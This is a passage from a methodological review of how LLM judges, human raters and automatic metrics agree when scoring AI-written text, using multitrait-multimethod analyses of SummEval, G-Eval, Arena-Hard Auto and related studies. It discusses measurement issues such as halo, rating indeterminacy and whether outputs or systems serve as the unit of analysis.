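Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale because agreement between people and model judges over all 150 items was highest on it, at 0.853, compared with 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The ranking did not hold on every benchmark, and 0–10 did best on MT-Bench. With 25 items per benchmark, an agreement of about 0.5 has a sampling error of roughly 0.15, so the best scale for a single task remains uncertain. A safer conclusion is that people and model judges should use the same scale, so that an effect of the scale is not mistaken for a difference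 between people and models.

Studies often change several parts of a scoring method at once. Anand rescored MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own prompt, 1–10 scale and reference answers instead of a general 0–5 rubric. On matched material, the share of variance due to differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. This result can help in choosing a protocol, but it doesn't show which of the three changes contributed to the increase.

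### Interchangeable and structurally different methods

The distinction between interchangeable and structurally different methods goes back to *Structural equation modeling of multitrait-multimethod data* (Eid, Nussbeck and colleagues, 2008). It depends on how a researcher obtains the methods. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart, 2015) explains it with ratings of university teaching. Students who rate the same professor are interchangeable methods, because a researcher can draw them at random from a pool of equivalent raters. The professor's self-report and the department head's report are structurally different methods. Each is fixed once the professor is chosen, and replacing one with the other could lose information.

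Raters in one pool should also have similar access to what they rate, as *A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods* points out. Structurally different sources can complement one another without being substitutes. For example, a therapy client's blood pressure adds to what the client reports but cannot replace it (Eid, Geiser and Koch, 2025, *Structural Equation Modeling of Multiple Rater Data*).

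For AI outputs, crowd workers recruited and instructed in the same way are interchangeable, while a human panel, an LLM judge and an automatic metric are structurally different. Interchangeable raters belong inside one method, where their agreement estimates reliability. An evaluator who entered two crowd workers as two methods could mistake this reliability for a validity coefficient. Geiser and colleagues add that the assumption of interchangeability can be tested, because interchangeable raters should have the same average level and the same loadings.

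*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts prompt variants as interchangeable only if they keep the same rubric, benchmark content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode. It treats the model and the scoring method as fixed choices. Averaging over more prompts reduces the error due to wording, but the effect of a fixed choice shrinks only if the evaluator also averages over other models or scoring methods.

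Researchers treat judge models either as a sample from a larger population or as distinct methods, and each treatment calls for a different statistical model. Li and colleagues treat their six judges as a sample, whereas Anand warns that six of his were not independent draws, because they were models from two vendors at three levels of capability. No one has a list of equivalent judges to sample from at random, so it is safer to treat each judge model as a separate method.

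### Prompts to the evaluated model as methods

The prompts discussed so far have been instructions to a judge. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which the methods are changes to the prompts given to the model under evaluation, such as paraphrases, translations, assigned roles or longer conversations. Each output is converted into a point in a geometric space. If a model answers five paraphrases of a political question, its average position is the centre of the five points, and its paraphrase instability is their average distance from that centre.

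This design tests whether a property of the model persists when the questioning changes, whereas crossing people, judges and metrics tests whether a given output keeps its score when the scorer changes. If a model gave the same answer to every paraphrase and a judge consistently overrated that answer, the geometric measure would not detect the judge's error.

The proposal also departs from Campbell and Fiske's design. Its traits are instability, position and coverage of different viewpoints, but its matrix links each metric to one trait and mostly to its own kind of prompt change. Because the same changes are not repeated across traits, the matrix lacks most of the comparisons between different traits under one method. The effect of paraphrasing also counts as method variance when measuring position and as the trait itself when measuring instability. Sakhawat and colleagues restrict the framework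 to meanings that shift gradually, and exclude arithmetic, formal logic and code, where changing one character can reverse a result.

### Outputs or systems as the unit

Suppose 17 systems each answer 100 questions, giving 1,700 outputs. Correlating two methods' scores across the outputs shows whether the methods pick out the same good answers, which matters to a developer who filters individual answers. Correlating the methods' average scores for the 17 systems shows whether they rank the systems similarly, which matters to someone choosing a system.

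The correlation between two methods across outputs can differ greatly from their correlation across systems, even in the same data. For example, two methods might share no bias, and the variance of each method's scores might consist of 0.10 from real differences between systems, 0.20 from real differences among a system's own answers, and 0.70 from random error. Across outputs, the methods correlate at 0.30. Averaging 100 answers per system divides the last two contributions by 100, so the correlation across systems is 0.102 / 0.109, or 0.94. A developer who relied on the 0.94 when filtering single answers would greatly overestimate how well the methods agree on them.

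Averaging removes only what varies from answer to answer. If one system always writes at length, a judge's bonus for length raises that system's average however many answers the judge reads. Anand derives a limit for this case. With one judge and unlimited questions, the reliability of system scores approaches

system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

where the second term in the denominator measures how far judges disagree about particular systems. Under his 0–5 rubric, the limit on MT-Bench was 0.798 for six current judges. It fell to 0.600 when he added a deliberately weak judge, an older one and a second copy of a judge already on the panel. When judges instead chose between two answers, the limit was 0.986, although this estimate came from only 11 systems and a different set of questions. A bias that all the judges share would count as system variance in this formula,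 so a high limit does not establish validity.

Correlations are also more uncertain when they are computed across few systems. A correlation of 0.60 across 17 systems has a usual 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.84. With 1,700 independent outputs, the interval would run from 0.57 to 0.63. Contreras computed a multitrait-multimethod matrix across 25 models, where a correlation of 0.50 would have an interval from 0.13 to 0.75. Many of the comparisons that Campbell and Fiske's criteria require involve differences smaller than the width of that interval.

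Adding one very weak system can make two scoring methods' results correlate. Suppose the two methods' scores are unrelated across 16 systems of similar quality. If a 17th system scores five standard deviations below the others on both methods, the correlation across all 17 is about 0.60, even though the methods agree only that this system is much worse than the rest. In Anand's pairwise comparisons, removing the 2023 models cut the share of variance due to systems from 33.7% to 19.8% in one presentation order and from 27.6% to 17.5% in the other. An evaluator choosing among current systems should compute the correlation on those systems alone.

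A large number of outputs can also overstate the evidence, because outputs from the same system or source text are not independent. In *RECOM* (2026), three judges each scored 10,000 items based on only 1,000 Reddit posts, and a confusing post can affect every answer to it. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates variance separately for five models' answers. These estimates imply that differences between scenarios made up 24% to 39% of the total variance, while repeated answers by one model to the same scenario added at most 9%. Adding scenarios therefore provides more information than collecting more answers to the same ones.

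If the 17 systems all answer the same 100 questions, and answers to the same question correlate at 0.2, then by the standard rule for averages the 1,700 outputs carry about as much information as 405 independent ones. Resampling whole questions, with all their answers, gives more accurate intervals for a correlation. Subtracting each question's average from its scores also shows whether two methods agree about the answers or only about which questions are hard. Pooling benchmarks raises the same problem on a larger scale. Li and colleagues report an overall agreement of 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, but agreement is below 0.6 on three of the six benchmarks.

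### Metrics that score only one trait

Many automatic metrics can't score every trait. Suppose people and a judge score accuracy, clarity and concision, but the metric scores only accuracy. The design then has seven scores instead of nine, and 21 correlations instead of 36.

Even with the incomplete matrix, an evaluator can test discrimination across methods by comparing the metric's accuracy scores with people's scores for accuracy and for clarity. But the metric scores only one trait, so the evaluator can't test discrimination within that method. The metric's bias remains hard to separate from its trait loading.

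Word overlap used to score accuracy and a readability formula used to score clarity are separate methods, even if both are called "automatic metrics", because they are different computations with different biases. If they were treated as one method, a low correlation between them would look like evidence that the method distinguishes accuracy from clarity, when the two scores have no method in common. The evaluator should either enter each metric as its own incomplete method or run one computation against a separate reference text for each trait.

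### Ratings with more than one defensible answer

Human ratings cause a different problem when the instructions can be read in several ways. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which a single rater would accept more than one rating as correct. For example, a rater may consider an insult between friends toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another, but has to choose one rating if the form allows only one answer.

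Suppose people and a judge would accept the same ratings for each of 100 outputs, and for 40 of them they would accept both "toxic" and "not toxic". If people always choose "not toxic" for those 40 and the judge always chooses "toxic", their ratings agree on only 60 outputs. Because the disagreement is systematic, it enters the matrix as method variance, although it reflects only how they choose between ratings they both accept.

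Guerdan and colleagues compared eight LLM judges on 11 rating tasks, using both forced choices and response sets, in which a rater marks every acceptable answer. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small ranked seventh by agreement with people's forced choices. When the comparison used response sets, Mistral ranked first, and Claude's consistency with people was 30% worse than Mistral's. The researchers had no human response sets for these tasks, so they reconstructed them under a range of assumptions. The rankings therefore show how large the error could be, but they don't establish which judge is better.

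Guerdan and colleagues prefer to tell raters how to resolve such cases, for instance by adding a "maybe" option with a clear rule for its use. Otherwise, raters can mark all acceptable answers, and the output's score is the share of raters who include "toxic". If raters have already made forced choices, a small set of paired ratings can help translate them. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as full response sets. If none of these options is available, Guerdan and colleagues advise comparing the distributions of ratings instead of majority votes. Their framework covers only scales with separate options, so it does not extend directly to fractional scores like those in the rating-scale experiment.

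### A layout for a small study

A small study of accuracy, clarity and concision could use 420 outputs. Ten systems of similar strength would answer the same 30 questions, giving 300 natural answers. The evaluator would also construct four answers of equal length to each question (120 in total), one for each combination of accurate or inaccurate and clear or unclear. Two people outside the rating panel would check every edit.

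| Method | Traits | Scores per output and trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 12 people | all three | 3 raters | 3,780 ratings |
| Judge A | all three | 2 runs | 2,520 calls |
| Judge B, from another model family | all three | 2 runs | 2,520 calls |
| Word-overlap metric | accuracy only | 1 computation | 420 values |

Each person gives 315 ratings and never scores the same output on two traits, so one rater's overall impression of an output can't link its scores on different traits. The judges score each trait in a separate call, and people and judges use the same 0–5 scale and definitions. Neither judge comes from a model family that wrote the constructed answers. Running judge A once on the natural answers with a reworded prompt would take 900 more calls and show how much its scores depend on the prompt's wording.

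Each repeated run must get a new reply from the judge model. Anand found that a cache in his connection to the models had at first returned stored replies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Logging a response identifier for every call exposes this fault. The evaluator should also count empty replies, which can remove a judge from part of the data without anyone noticing.

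The raw data have one row per score, or 9,240 rows in all:

| Output | Set | Source | Question | Trait | Method | Rater or run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 017 | natural | system 4 | 9 | accuracy | people | rater 7 | 4 |
| 017 | natural | system 4 | 9 | clarity | judge A | run 2 | 3 |
| 334 | constructed | accurate, unclear | 9 | accuracy | metric | – | 2.5 |

Other columns record the prompt version and the response identifier. Averaging over raters and runs then gives one row per output with ten scores: three from the panel, three from each of the two judges and one from the metric. Of the 45 correlations between these scores, 12 are validity coefficients, nine compare different traits within one method, and 24 share neither trait nor method. The evaluator computes one matrix for the natural answers and another for the constructed ones, and resamples whole questions to get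 the intervals. The study can support conclusions about individual answers, but not about the ranking of systems, because with ten systems a correlation of 0.60 has an interval from −0.05 to 0.89.

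## What do the matrices show when people, LLM judges and metrics score the same texts?

The most direct application of the design to AI-written text is a matrix by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*. They computed it to demonstrate MetricEval, a framework that applies checks from educational testing to scores of machine-written text. Their LLM judges ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have replaced, so the results for judges are out of date. The human scores are less dated, and researchers were still reanalysing the same summaries in 2026.

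### The SummEval summaries

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts and five crowd workers score machine-written summaries of 100 news articles on four qualities, each on a scale of 1 to 5. Coherence is how well the summary fits together as a whole, and fluency is the quality of its individual sentences. Consistency is whether the article supports the summary's claims, and relevance is whether the summary selects the important content.

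One article reported that a soldier of the Queen's Guard had slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. A summary of it reads as if the tourist who filmed the fall had slipped. Experts gave this summary an average of 2.0 for consistency and 4.7 for fluency. They gave another summary, which contains the words "camera camera camera", 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. Crowd workers hardly separated the two qualities. They gave one summary 3.4 for both, and the other 3.2 for consistency and 2.8 for fluency. Fabbri and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so they show only that a summary can be strong on one quality and weak on the other, and that experts can notice the difference. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) reports near-zero agreement when other annotators used these four qualities, and it kept only coherence and consistency.

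### Three experts as three methods

Xiao and colleagues treated each expert as a method and compared their scores for 17 summarisation systems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two sets of scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.40 means 70% of the pairs are in the same order. Tau is usually lower than an ordinary correlation. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.70 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89.

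The table gives the twelve validity coefficients. The value in brackets beside each is the highest correlation between either of its two scores and either expert's score for a different quality. Coefficients in bold are lower than their bracketed values and so fail a discriminant criterion.

| | Experts 1 and 2 | Experts 1 and 3 | Experts 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.79 (0.74) | **0.69** (0.72) | 0.81 (0.66) |
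| Consistency | 0.74 (0.67) | 0.79 (0.52) | 0.68 (0.67) |
| Fluency | **0.53** (0.74) | **0.63** (0.72) | **0.40** (0.60) |
| Relevance | 0.79 (0.74) | 0.78 (0.72) | 0.72 (0.67) |

Xiao and colleagues write that, except for coherence and relevance, an expert's scores for different qualities correlate less than different experts' scores for the same quality. A single expert's scores for coherence and relevance correlate at 0.65 to 0.71, almost as highly as different experts' scores for coherence. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have scored one characteristic under two names.

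That reading leaves out fluency, which fails far more clearly. Expert 1's fluency scores correlate at 0.74 with expert 2's relevance scores and at 0.72 with expert 3's, but at only 0.53 and 0.63 with the same experts' fluency scores. All three correlations between experts' fluency scores are lower than some correlations between scores for different qualities, both across experts and within one expert's scores. Of the nine coefficients for the other qualities, only the one for coherence between experts 1 and 3 fails.

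The high correlation between coherence and relevance also depends little on whether the same expert scored both qualities. It averages 0.67 when one expert scored both and 0.65 when different experts did. Across all pairs of different qualities, the averages are 0.47 within an expert and 0.49 between experts. The scores therefore show no sign of a bias peculiar to individual experts. Either systems that write coherent summaries also tend to select relevant content, or all three experts share a tendency to score the two qualities alike.

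The matrix can't separate these possibilities, because three experts with the same instructions are nearly interchangeable as raters. Detecting a bias they share would require a different kind of method.

### What 17 systems can establish

The values in the matrix confirm that the correlations were calculated across systems, although the scores come from 1,700 summaries. Seventeen systems form 136 pairs, and tau changes by 1/68, or about 0.015, when two sets of scores go from agreeing to disagreeing on the order of one pair. If no systems tie, every tau must be a multiple of 1/68. All 36 correlations among the coherence, fluency and relevance scores match such a multiple to two decimals. Some of those involving consistency don't, probably because systems tied on that quality. Fabbri and colleagues describe 16 rated systems, but most of the correlations they report also match multiples of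 1/68, so their table seems to cover 17 as well.

With so few systems, the values are imprecise. If two sets of scores were unrelated, tau would vary around zero with a standard error of about 0.18. A common approximation gives 95% intervals of 0.47 to 0.84 for a tau of 0.70 and 0.06 to 0.65 for a tau of 0.40.

The failure of coherence between experts 1 and 3 therefore means little, because their agreement of 0.69 is only one pair of systems below expert 1's correlation between coherence and relevance, 0.71. For fluency, the difference between 0.53 and 0.74 is 14 pairs of systems, and agreement falls short for every pair of experts. Chance is a less likely explanation there, but the three failures are not independent evidence because each comparison uses the same 17 systems.

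### How four factors can fit and still overlap

Xiao and colleagues also fitted a factor model to the expert scores. It represents each quality as a hidden variable, or factor, that affects all three experts' scores for that quality and no other scores. The model fit the scores very well by the usual standards, with a comparative fit index of 0.999 (the maximum is 1) and an approximation error of 0.047 (values below 0.05 count as good). But the factors for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.86.

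These results are compatible because fit measures how closely a model reproduces the correlations in the data, and in this model the correlation between two factors can take whatever value reproduces them best. Expert 1's coherence score has a loading of 0.90 and expert 2's has a loading of 0.88, so their predicted correlation is 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.79. Expert 2's relevance score has a loading of 0.85, and the coherence and relevance factors correlate at 0.86, so its predicted correlation with expert 1's coherence score is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.86 = 0.66. If the observed correlation between those two scores had been 0.15, a factor correlation of 0.20 would have fitted it just as well.

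Good fit thus supports the way the model assigns scores to factors, but it doesn't show that the factors are clearly distinct. A more direct test would compare the model with one in which coherence and relevance form a single factor. The two factors correlate at 0.86, so they share 74% of their variance. The experts are the only method in the model, so any tendency they all share would contribute to that correlation.

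The factor model uses the raw five-point scores, so its unit of analysis is the individual summary. Agreement on fluency looks much stronger at this level, because all three experts' scores load on the fluency factor at 0.88 or more. The fitted thresholds between scale points imply that the experts gave the top fluency score to between 79% and 86% of summaries. They may have agreed about the few plainly disfluent summaries, while the ranking of systems depended on small differences between systems that rarely produced one. This could explain the weak agreement on fluency across systems, but not why expert 1's fluency scores followed the other experts' relevance scores so closely.

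### Experts and G-Eval

The judges in the 2023 analysis used G-Eval, which gives a language model a separate prompt for each quality, along with evaluation reasoning that the model has generated. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *G-Eval* for tasks without human-written reference texts. With GPT-4 as the judge, they reported a rank correlation of 0.514 with human scores of summaries, well above earlier methods. This correlation doesn't show whether the judge distinguished the four qualities from one another.

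In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues crossed the four qualities with three methods: the expert panel, G-Eval with GPT-3.5 and G-Eval with GPT-4. The part of the matrix for the panel and GPT-4 follows, with validity coefficients in bold.

| | GPT-4: coherence | GPT-4: consistency | GPT-4: fluency | GPT-4: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: coherence | **0.65** | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Experts: consistency | 0.62 | **0.72** | 0.50 | 0.63 |
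| Experts: fluency | 0.75 | 0.47 | **0.60** | 0.71 |
| Experts: relevance | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | **0.76** |

Each bold value should be the highest in its row and column. This is true for consistency and, by a margin of one pair of systems, for relevance. GPT-4's coherence score agreed more closely with the experts' fluency and relevance scores (0.75 for both) than with their coherence scores (0.65). Its fluency score also agreed more closely with the experts' relevance scores than with their fluency scores.

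GPT-4's scores for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the expert panel. Of GPT-4's four validity coefficients, only the one for consistency (0.72) also exceeded every correlation between consistency and another trait within each method, the highest of which was 0.71. None of GPT-3.5's four coefficients passed even the comparison across methods.

Averages over the whole matrix make the pattern easier to see:

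| Methods compared | Same quality | Different qualities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert and another | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Expert panel and GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Expert panel and GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

GPT-4 agreed with the panel about as well as one expert agreed with another when both scored the same quality. But its scores for one quality agreed almost as well with the panel's scores for a different quality, so most of what it shared with the experts was a general ranking of the systems. The gap between same-quality and different-quality agreement would also be small if the qualities were in fact strongly related, but the experts scored the same systems and their gap was 0.21. The comparison slightly favours the LLM judges, because the panel's combined scores contain less random error than a single expert's.

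GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with each other no more than GPT-3.5 agreed with the expert panel. These data therefore show no sign of a large bias that the two judges share and the experts lack, but with only 17 systems, a moderate one could easily go undetected.

The expert fluency scores are weak, which makes G-Eval harder to judge. The 0.75 correlation between GPT-4's coherence score and expert fluency may be partly due to a flaw in the expert scores, since the experts' fluency ranking resembles their relevance ranking. Xiao and colleagues warn that such problems can spread when developers train or validate new metrics on the same ratings.

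### SummaQA and the copying of text

Xiao and colleagues contrast G-Eval with SummaQA, an automatic metric that deletes names from the article and tests whether a question-answering model can restore them using the summary. They report that SummaQA responds only to consistency and prefer it for measuring consistency, although GPT-4's consistency score agreed slightly better with the experts' ratings.

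In the original figures from Fabbri and colleagues, SummaQA's correlation with the experts was 0.60 for consistency, 0.41 for fluency, 0.22 for relevance and 0.12 for coherence. The value for fluency is more than twice the standard error, so it is too strong to say that SummaQA correlates only with consistency. But it distinguishes between the qualities better than G-Eval, whose correlations with the experts were high for every quality.

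Fabbri and colleagues also measured the average length of the passages that each summary copied from its article, and this measure has nearly the same profile as SummaQA. It correlated with the experts' scores at 0.65 for consistency, 0.39 for fluency, 0.29 for relevance and 0.16 for coherence. A copied sentence is usually true to its source and keeps the names that SummaQA checks for. SummaQA's apparent specificity could therefore come at least partly from copying. Testing this would require faithful summaries in new wording and unfaithful ones made from copied fragments.

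### Seventeen newer judges on the same summaries

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 open-weight models score 1,600 SummEval summaries on one quality per prompt. The summaries predate modern chatbots. The models have between 0.8 and 14 billion parameters, so the findings may not carry over to the strongest current judges.

Cong and colleagues used a many-facet Rasch model, which expresses the chance of each score on a logarithmic scale of odds:

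log odds of the next higher score = Q − R − D − S

Q is the summary's quality, R is the rater's severity, D is how hard it is to score well on the particular quality being scored, and S is the difficulty of that step on the scale. Fitting the model separately to the human scores and to the judges' scores gave two estimates of Q for each summary, which were then compared.

The estimates from people and LLM judges correlated at 0.37. Random error explains little of why the correlation is so low. The reliabilities were 0.86 for people and 0.95 for the judges, so the usual correction raises the correlation only to 0.41. The choice of raters had a larger effect. When Cong and colleagues dropped all judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.41. When they also dropped the crowd workers, leaving three experts, it rose to 0.69. Anyone who reports a judge's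 agreement with humans on SummEval should therefore specify whether those humans were experts or crowd workers.

The 0.69 applies to overall quality, because the model gives each summary a single Q for all four qualities. The model accounts for some qualities being harder to score well on than others, but it has no term for a summary that is strong on one quality and weak on another. It therefore can't provide the discriminant comparisons of a multitrait-multimethod matrix, although the underlying scores could.

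This also affects the study's main result. For each summary and quality, Cong and colleagues averaged the distance between the actual scores and the scores the model predicted, and treated a large distance as a sign that the case is hard to judge. People and LLM judges hardly agreed on which cases were hard (a correlation of 0.15). With each group's median distance as the cut-off, consistency was hard in 75% of cases for the judges and 51% for people, while coherence was hard in 35% for the judges and 57% for people.

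But raters can agree perfectly and still produce a large distance. For the summary with "camera camera camera", the model would predict similar scores for consistency and fluency, apart from the general difference between those qualities. The experts' averages of 5.0 and 1.7 would both be far from the predictions, and the model would class an easy case as hard. So the judges' large distances for consistency could partly mean that they scored it separately from general quality, as GPT-4's results in the 2023 matrix also suggest. Disagreement also plays a part, because the distances for consistency were larger where the judges agreed less, with a rank correlation of −0.62 on one measure of agreement. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the distances may reflect structure missing from the model. They tested a version in which each rater could treat the qualities differently, and people and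 judges still hardly agreed on the hard cases. Adding a term for each summary's particular strengths and weaknesses would address the problem more directly.

### When a coherence score predicts accuracy

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied a task without a fixed right answer. Five language models each wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all the interpretations for coherence, correctness, faithfulness to the context and two kinds of harmful content. Trained people scored 60 of them, 12 per model, for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

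Across the five models, the judge's coherence score was the best predictor of human-rated accuracy:

| | Judge: coherence | Judge: correctness | Judge: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: accuracy | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| People: nuance | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| People: coherence | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At face value, this is a failure of discriminant validity. The judge's coherence score agrees least with people's coherence score, which the judge's correctness and faithfulness scores predict almost perfectly.

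Five models are too few to support that conclusion. The correlation of 0.63 has a p-value of 0.25. Han and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the correlations of 0.90, but counting over the 120 possible orders of five models gives 0.08. The judge's coherence scores also barely varied. Four of the models averaged between 4.994 and 5.000 on a five-point scale, and the judge gave the maximum to 59 of the 60 interpretations that people had scored. The fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.882 and often broke off in mid-sentence. The coherence score may mainly have detected broken or contradictory sentences, and the order of the other four models rests on differences of a few thousandths of a point.

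Individual cases show more clearly what the scores meant. When a speaker exclaimed "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People rated this interpretation 4.89 on average, but the judge gave it 2.00 for faithfulness because it added something the speaker had not said. For the fragment "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", a model described a speaker with extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this the maximum of 5.00, and people gave it 2.22. People looked for the intended meaning, while the judge's explanations referred to the literal wording.

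Such disagreements may arise because the judge and people scored different things under similar names, rather than from bias in scoring the same trait. The judge used the definitions of a commercial evaluation service, while people used a rubric for qualitative research. A multitrait-multimethod matrix assumes that every method uses the same definition of each trait. If the definitions differ, we can't tell from a low validity coefficient which method is at fault.

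### How few full matrices there are

Most validation studies still report only agreement on the same quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists 13 studies that correlated judges' scores with those of medical or other experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. GPT-4's average in the 2023 matrix was nearly the same, 0.68 on a different measure of correlation, but it hardly separated most of the qualities.

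*Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) comes close to the full crossing of people, LLM judges and metrics. All three scored the same answers to statistics problems, and people scored several qualities. The metrics included BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words. None of these metrics agreed with people nearly as well as the LLM judges did. The paper ranks the scoring methods for each quality but doesn't present a multitrait-multimethod matrix, so a judge that gave an answer the same general score for every quality could still have ranked first.

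Other recent matrices leave out one of the groups. Contreras's matrix correlates two questionnaires that language models answered about themselves, while the human and judge ratings of the models' responses are analyzed separately. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* properly crosses traits and methods, with average validity coefficients of 0.69 and 0.61 on two collections of chatbot conversations. Scores met all three criteria in 75% and 63% of the tests. As its title indicates, the method uses no outside annotations, so these pass rates don't show whether people would agree with the scores.

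Research on human speech suggests that the missing comparisons matter for newer judges too. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring rules to make 880 automated raters, and used them to score 189 interviews for signs of depression. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between patients explained 10.5%. Only 4% of the raters gave scores that correlated significantly more strongly with patients' self-reported depression than with the severity of their post-traumatic stress. This was a hard test because the two conditions correlated at 0.84 in this group.

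Researchers could fill much of the gap with existing material. SummEval contains the summaries, the expert and crowd scores, and a range of automatic metrics. The *MetricEval* code by Xiao and colleagues (2023) computes a matrix from a table of scores once the user has labelled each column with its trait and method. Adding a current LLM judge would take 6,400 calls, one for each of the four qualities in each of the 1,600 summaries.

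## Do LLM judges score separate qualities or one overall impression?

An LLM judge that returns five sub-scores for an answer may have assessed five qualities or reported one overall opinion five times. On the SummEval summaries, G-Eval's scores for different qualities overlapped heavily, although it used a separate prompt for each. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) treats such overlap as a threat to the discriminant validity of LLM judges in general. The suspected cause is halo, in which the judge's overall impression makes the scores more closely related than the qualities themselves are. Halo is hard to measure because an answer that is good in one way is often good in others.

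### Why correlated sub-scores do not prove halo

In the score model, scores for two traits from one method correlate at a²φ + b², where φ is the correlation between the traits, a² is the share of each score's variance due to the trait, and b² is the share due to the method, in this case halo. Suppose a judge's sub-scores contain no random error and correlate at 0.93. The traits could correlate at 0.93 with no halo, or they could correlate at 0.30 with halo making up 90% of the variance in each score (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 = 0.93). These two cases can't be distinguished from the judge's scores alone.

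An LLM judge's sub-scores can each agree with people's scores for that quality even if the judge measures only one overall impression. Suppose people's scores for accuracy and for clarity each correlate at 0.80 with the overall quality of an answer. A judge that measured overall quality perfectly and entered the same number in both fields would then correlate at 0.80 with people on both. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) found something similar for second-language writing in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*. They prompted language models for a single overall score, and it correlated strongly with human scores for separate aspects of the writing, in some cases more strongly than the score the models gave when prompted for that aspect.

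*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that models agreed with people better on one overall score than on separate traits. We would expect this if the models judged general quality better than its parts, but also if people's scores for single traits were noisier than their overall scores.

### Five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

The apparently strongest evidence that LLM judges merge separate criteria into one overall impression comes from Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that users had put to chatbots. An LLM judge compares each system's answer with a baseline model's answer. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) used four judges. In a single reply, each judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much weight each criterion deserved for that question,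 and gave an overall verdict. Each verdict was on a five-step scale from much worse to much better, which the researchers converted to scores of 1 to 5.

The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges, exceeded 0.93. Feuer and colleagues used the five criterion scores to predict the overall verdict, allowing for curved relations and interactions between criteria. The table gives the share of variance in the verdicts that the scores did not explain. The researchers ran two of the judges both with and without written reasoning.

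| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | – |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

Criterion scores can agree closely with one another and still predict the overall verdict poorly, because five identical scores predict it no better than one. If that one score correlates at 0.30 with the verdict, the criteria together explain 9% of the variance in the verdict. These findings seem to conflict only if we assume that an overall impression that determined every criterion score would also determine the verdict.

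The prompt tells the judge to weight the criteria differently for different questions, while a regression uses fixed weights. If the criteria really correlated at 0.93 on single answers, this difference can't be the main reason for the unexplained variance in the verdicts. Even if the judge based each verdict on just one criterion, chosen afresh for each question, the plain average of the five scores would still explain about 94% of the variance, because the five scores would be nearly identical. So either the verdicts depended on something other than the five criteria, such as chance, or the criteria correlated much less than 0.93 on single answers.

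The second possibility could be due to the unit of analysis. Feuer and colleagues do not state whether they calculated the correlations between criteria from individual judgments, as they did the regression, or from each system's average scores. Suppose two criteria correlate at only 0.40 on single answers, and half of that correlation arises because some systems are better than others on both. If the same scores were averaged over 500 questions per system, they would correlate at 0.99. The judges could therefore separate the criteria fairly well on single answers and still rank the systems almost identically on each.

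The systems behind the reported correlations also differed enormously in quality, ranging from OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters, to GPT-4. A model that small writes answers that are bad on almost any criterion, so real differences in quality could explain much of the correlation across these systems.

When Feuer and colleagues converted the judgments to Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players, the share of variance explained by the criteria rose to 99.8%. They concluded that the conversion hides uncertainty. Averaging over 500 questions would remove most of the random variation even without the conversion. Also, none of their sets has more than 12 systems, so with one row per system, the 20 terms in the more flexible regression would fit any set of ratings perfectly.

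Some of the unexplained variance comes from unreadable replies, which the researchers counted as ties. In the two runs without reasoning, 13.5% and 16.7% of DeepSeek's criterion scores were unreadable. Unreadable replies can't account for QwQ's results, because QwQ's rate fell from 5.2% in one run to 0.8% in the other while the unexplained share stayed at about 60%.

The rubric may also have created some of the overlap. Its definitions of correctness and conciseness both state that short answers typically score higher, and correctness includes following instructions about style. A judge that followed these definitions would give correlated scores even without a halo effect.

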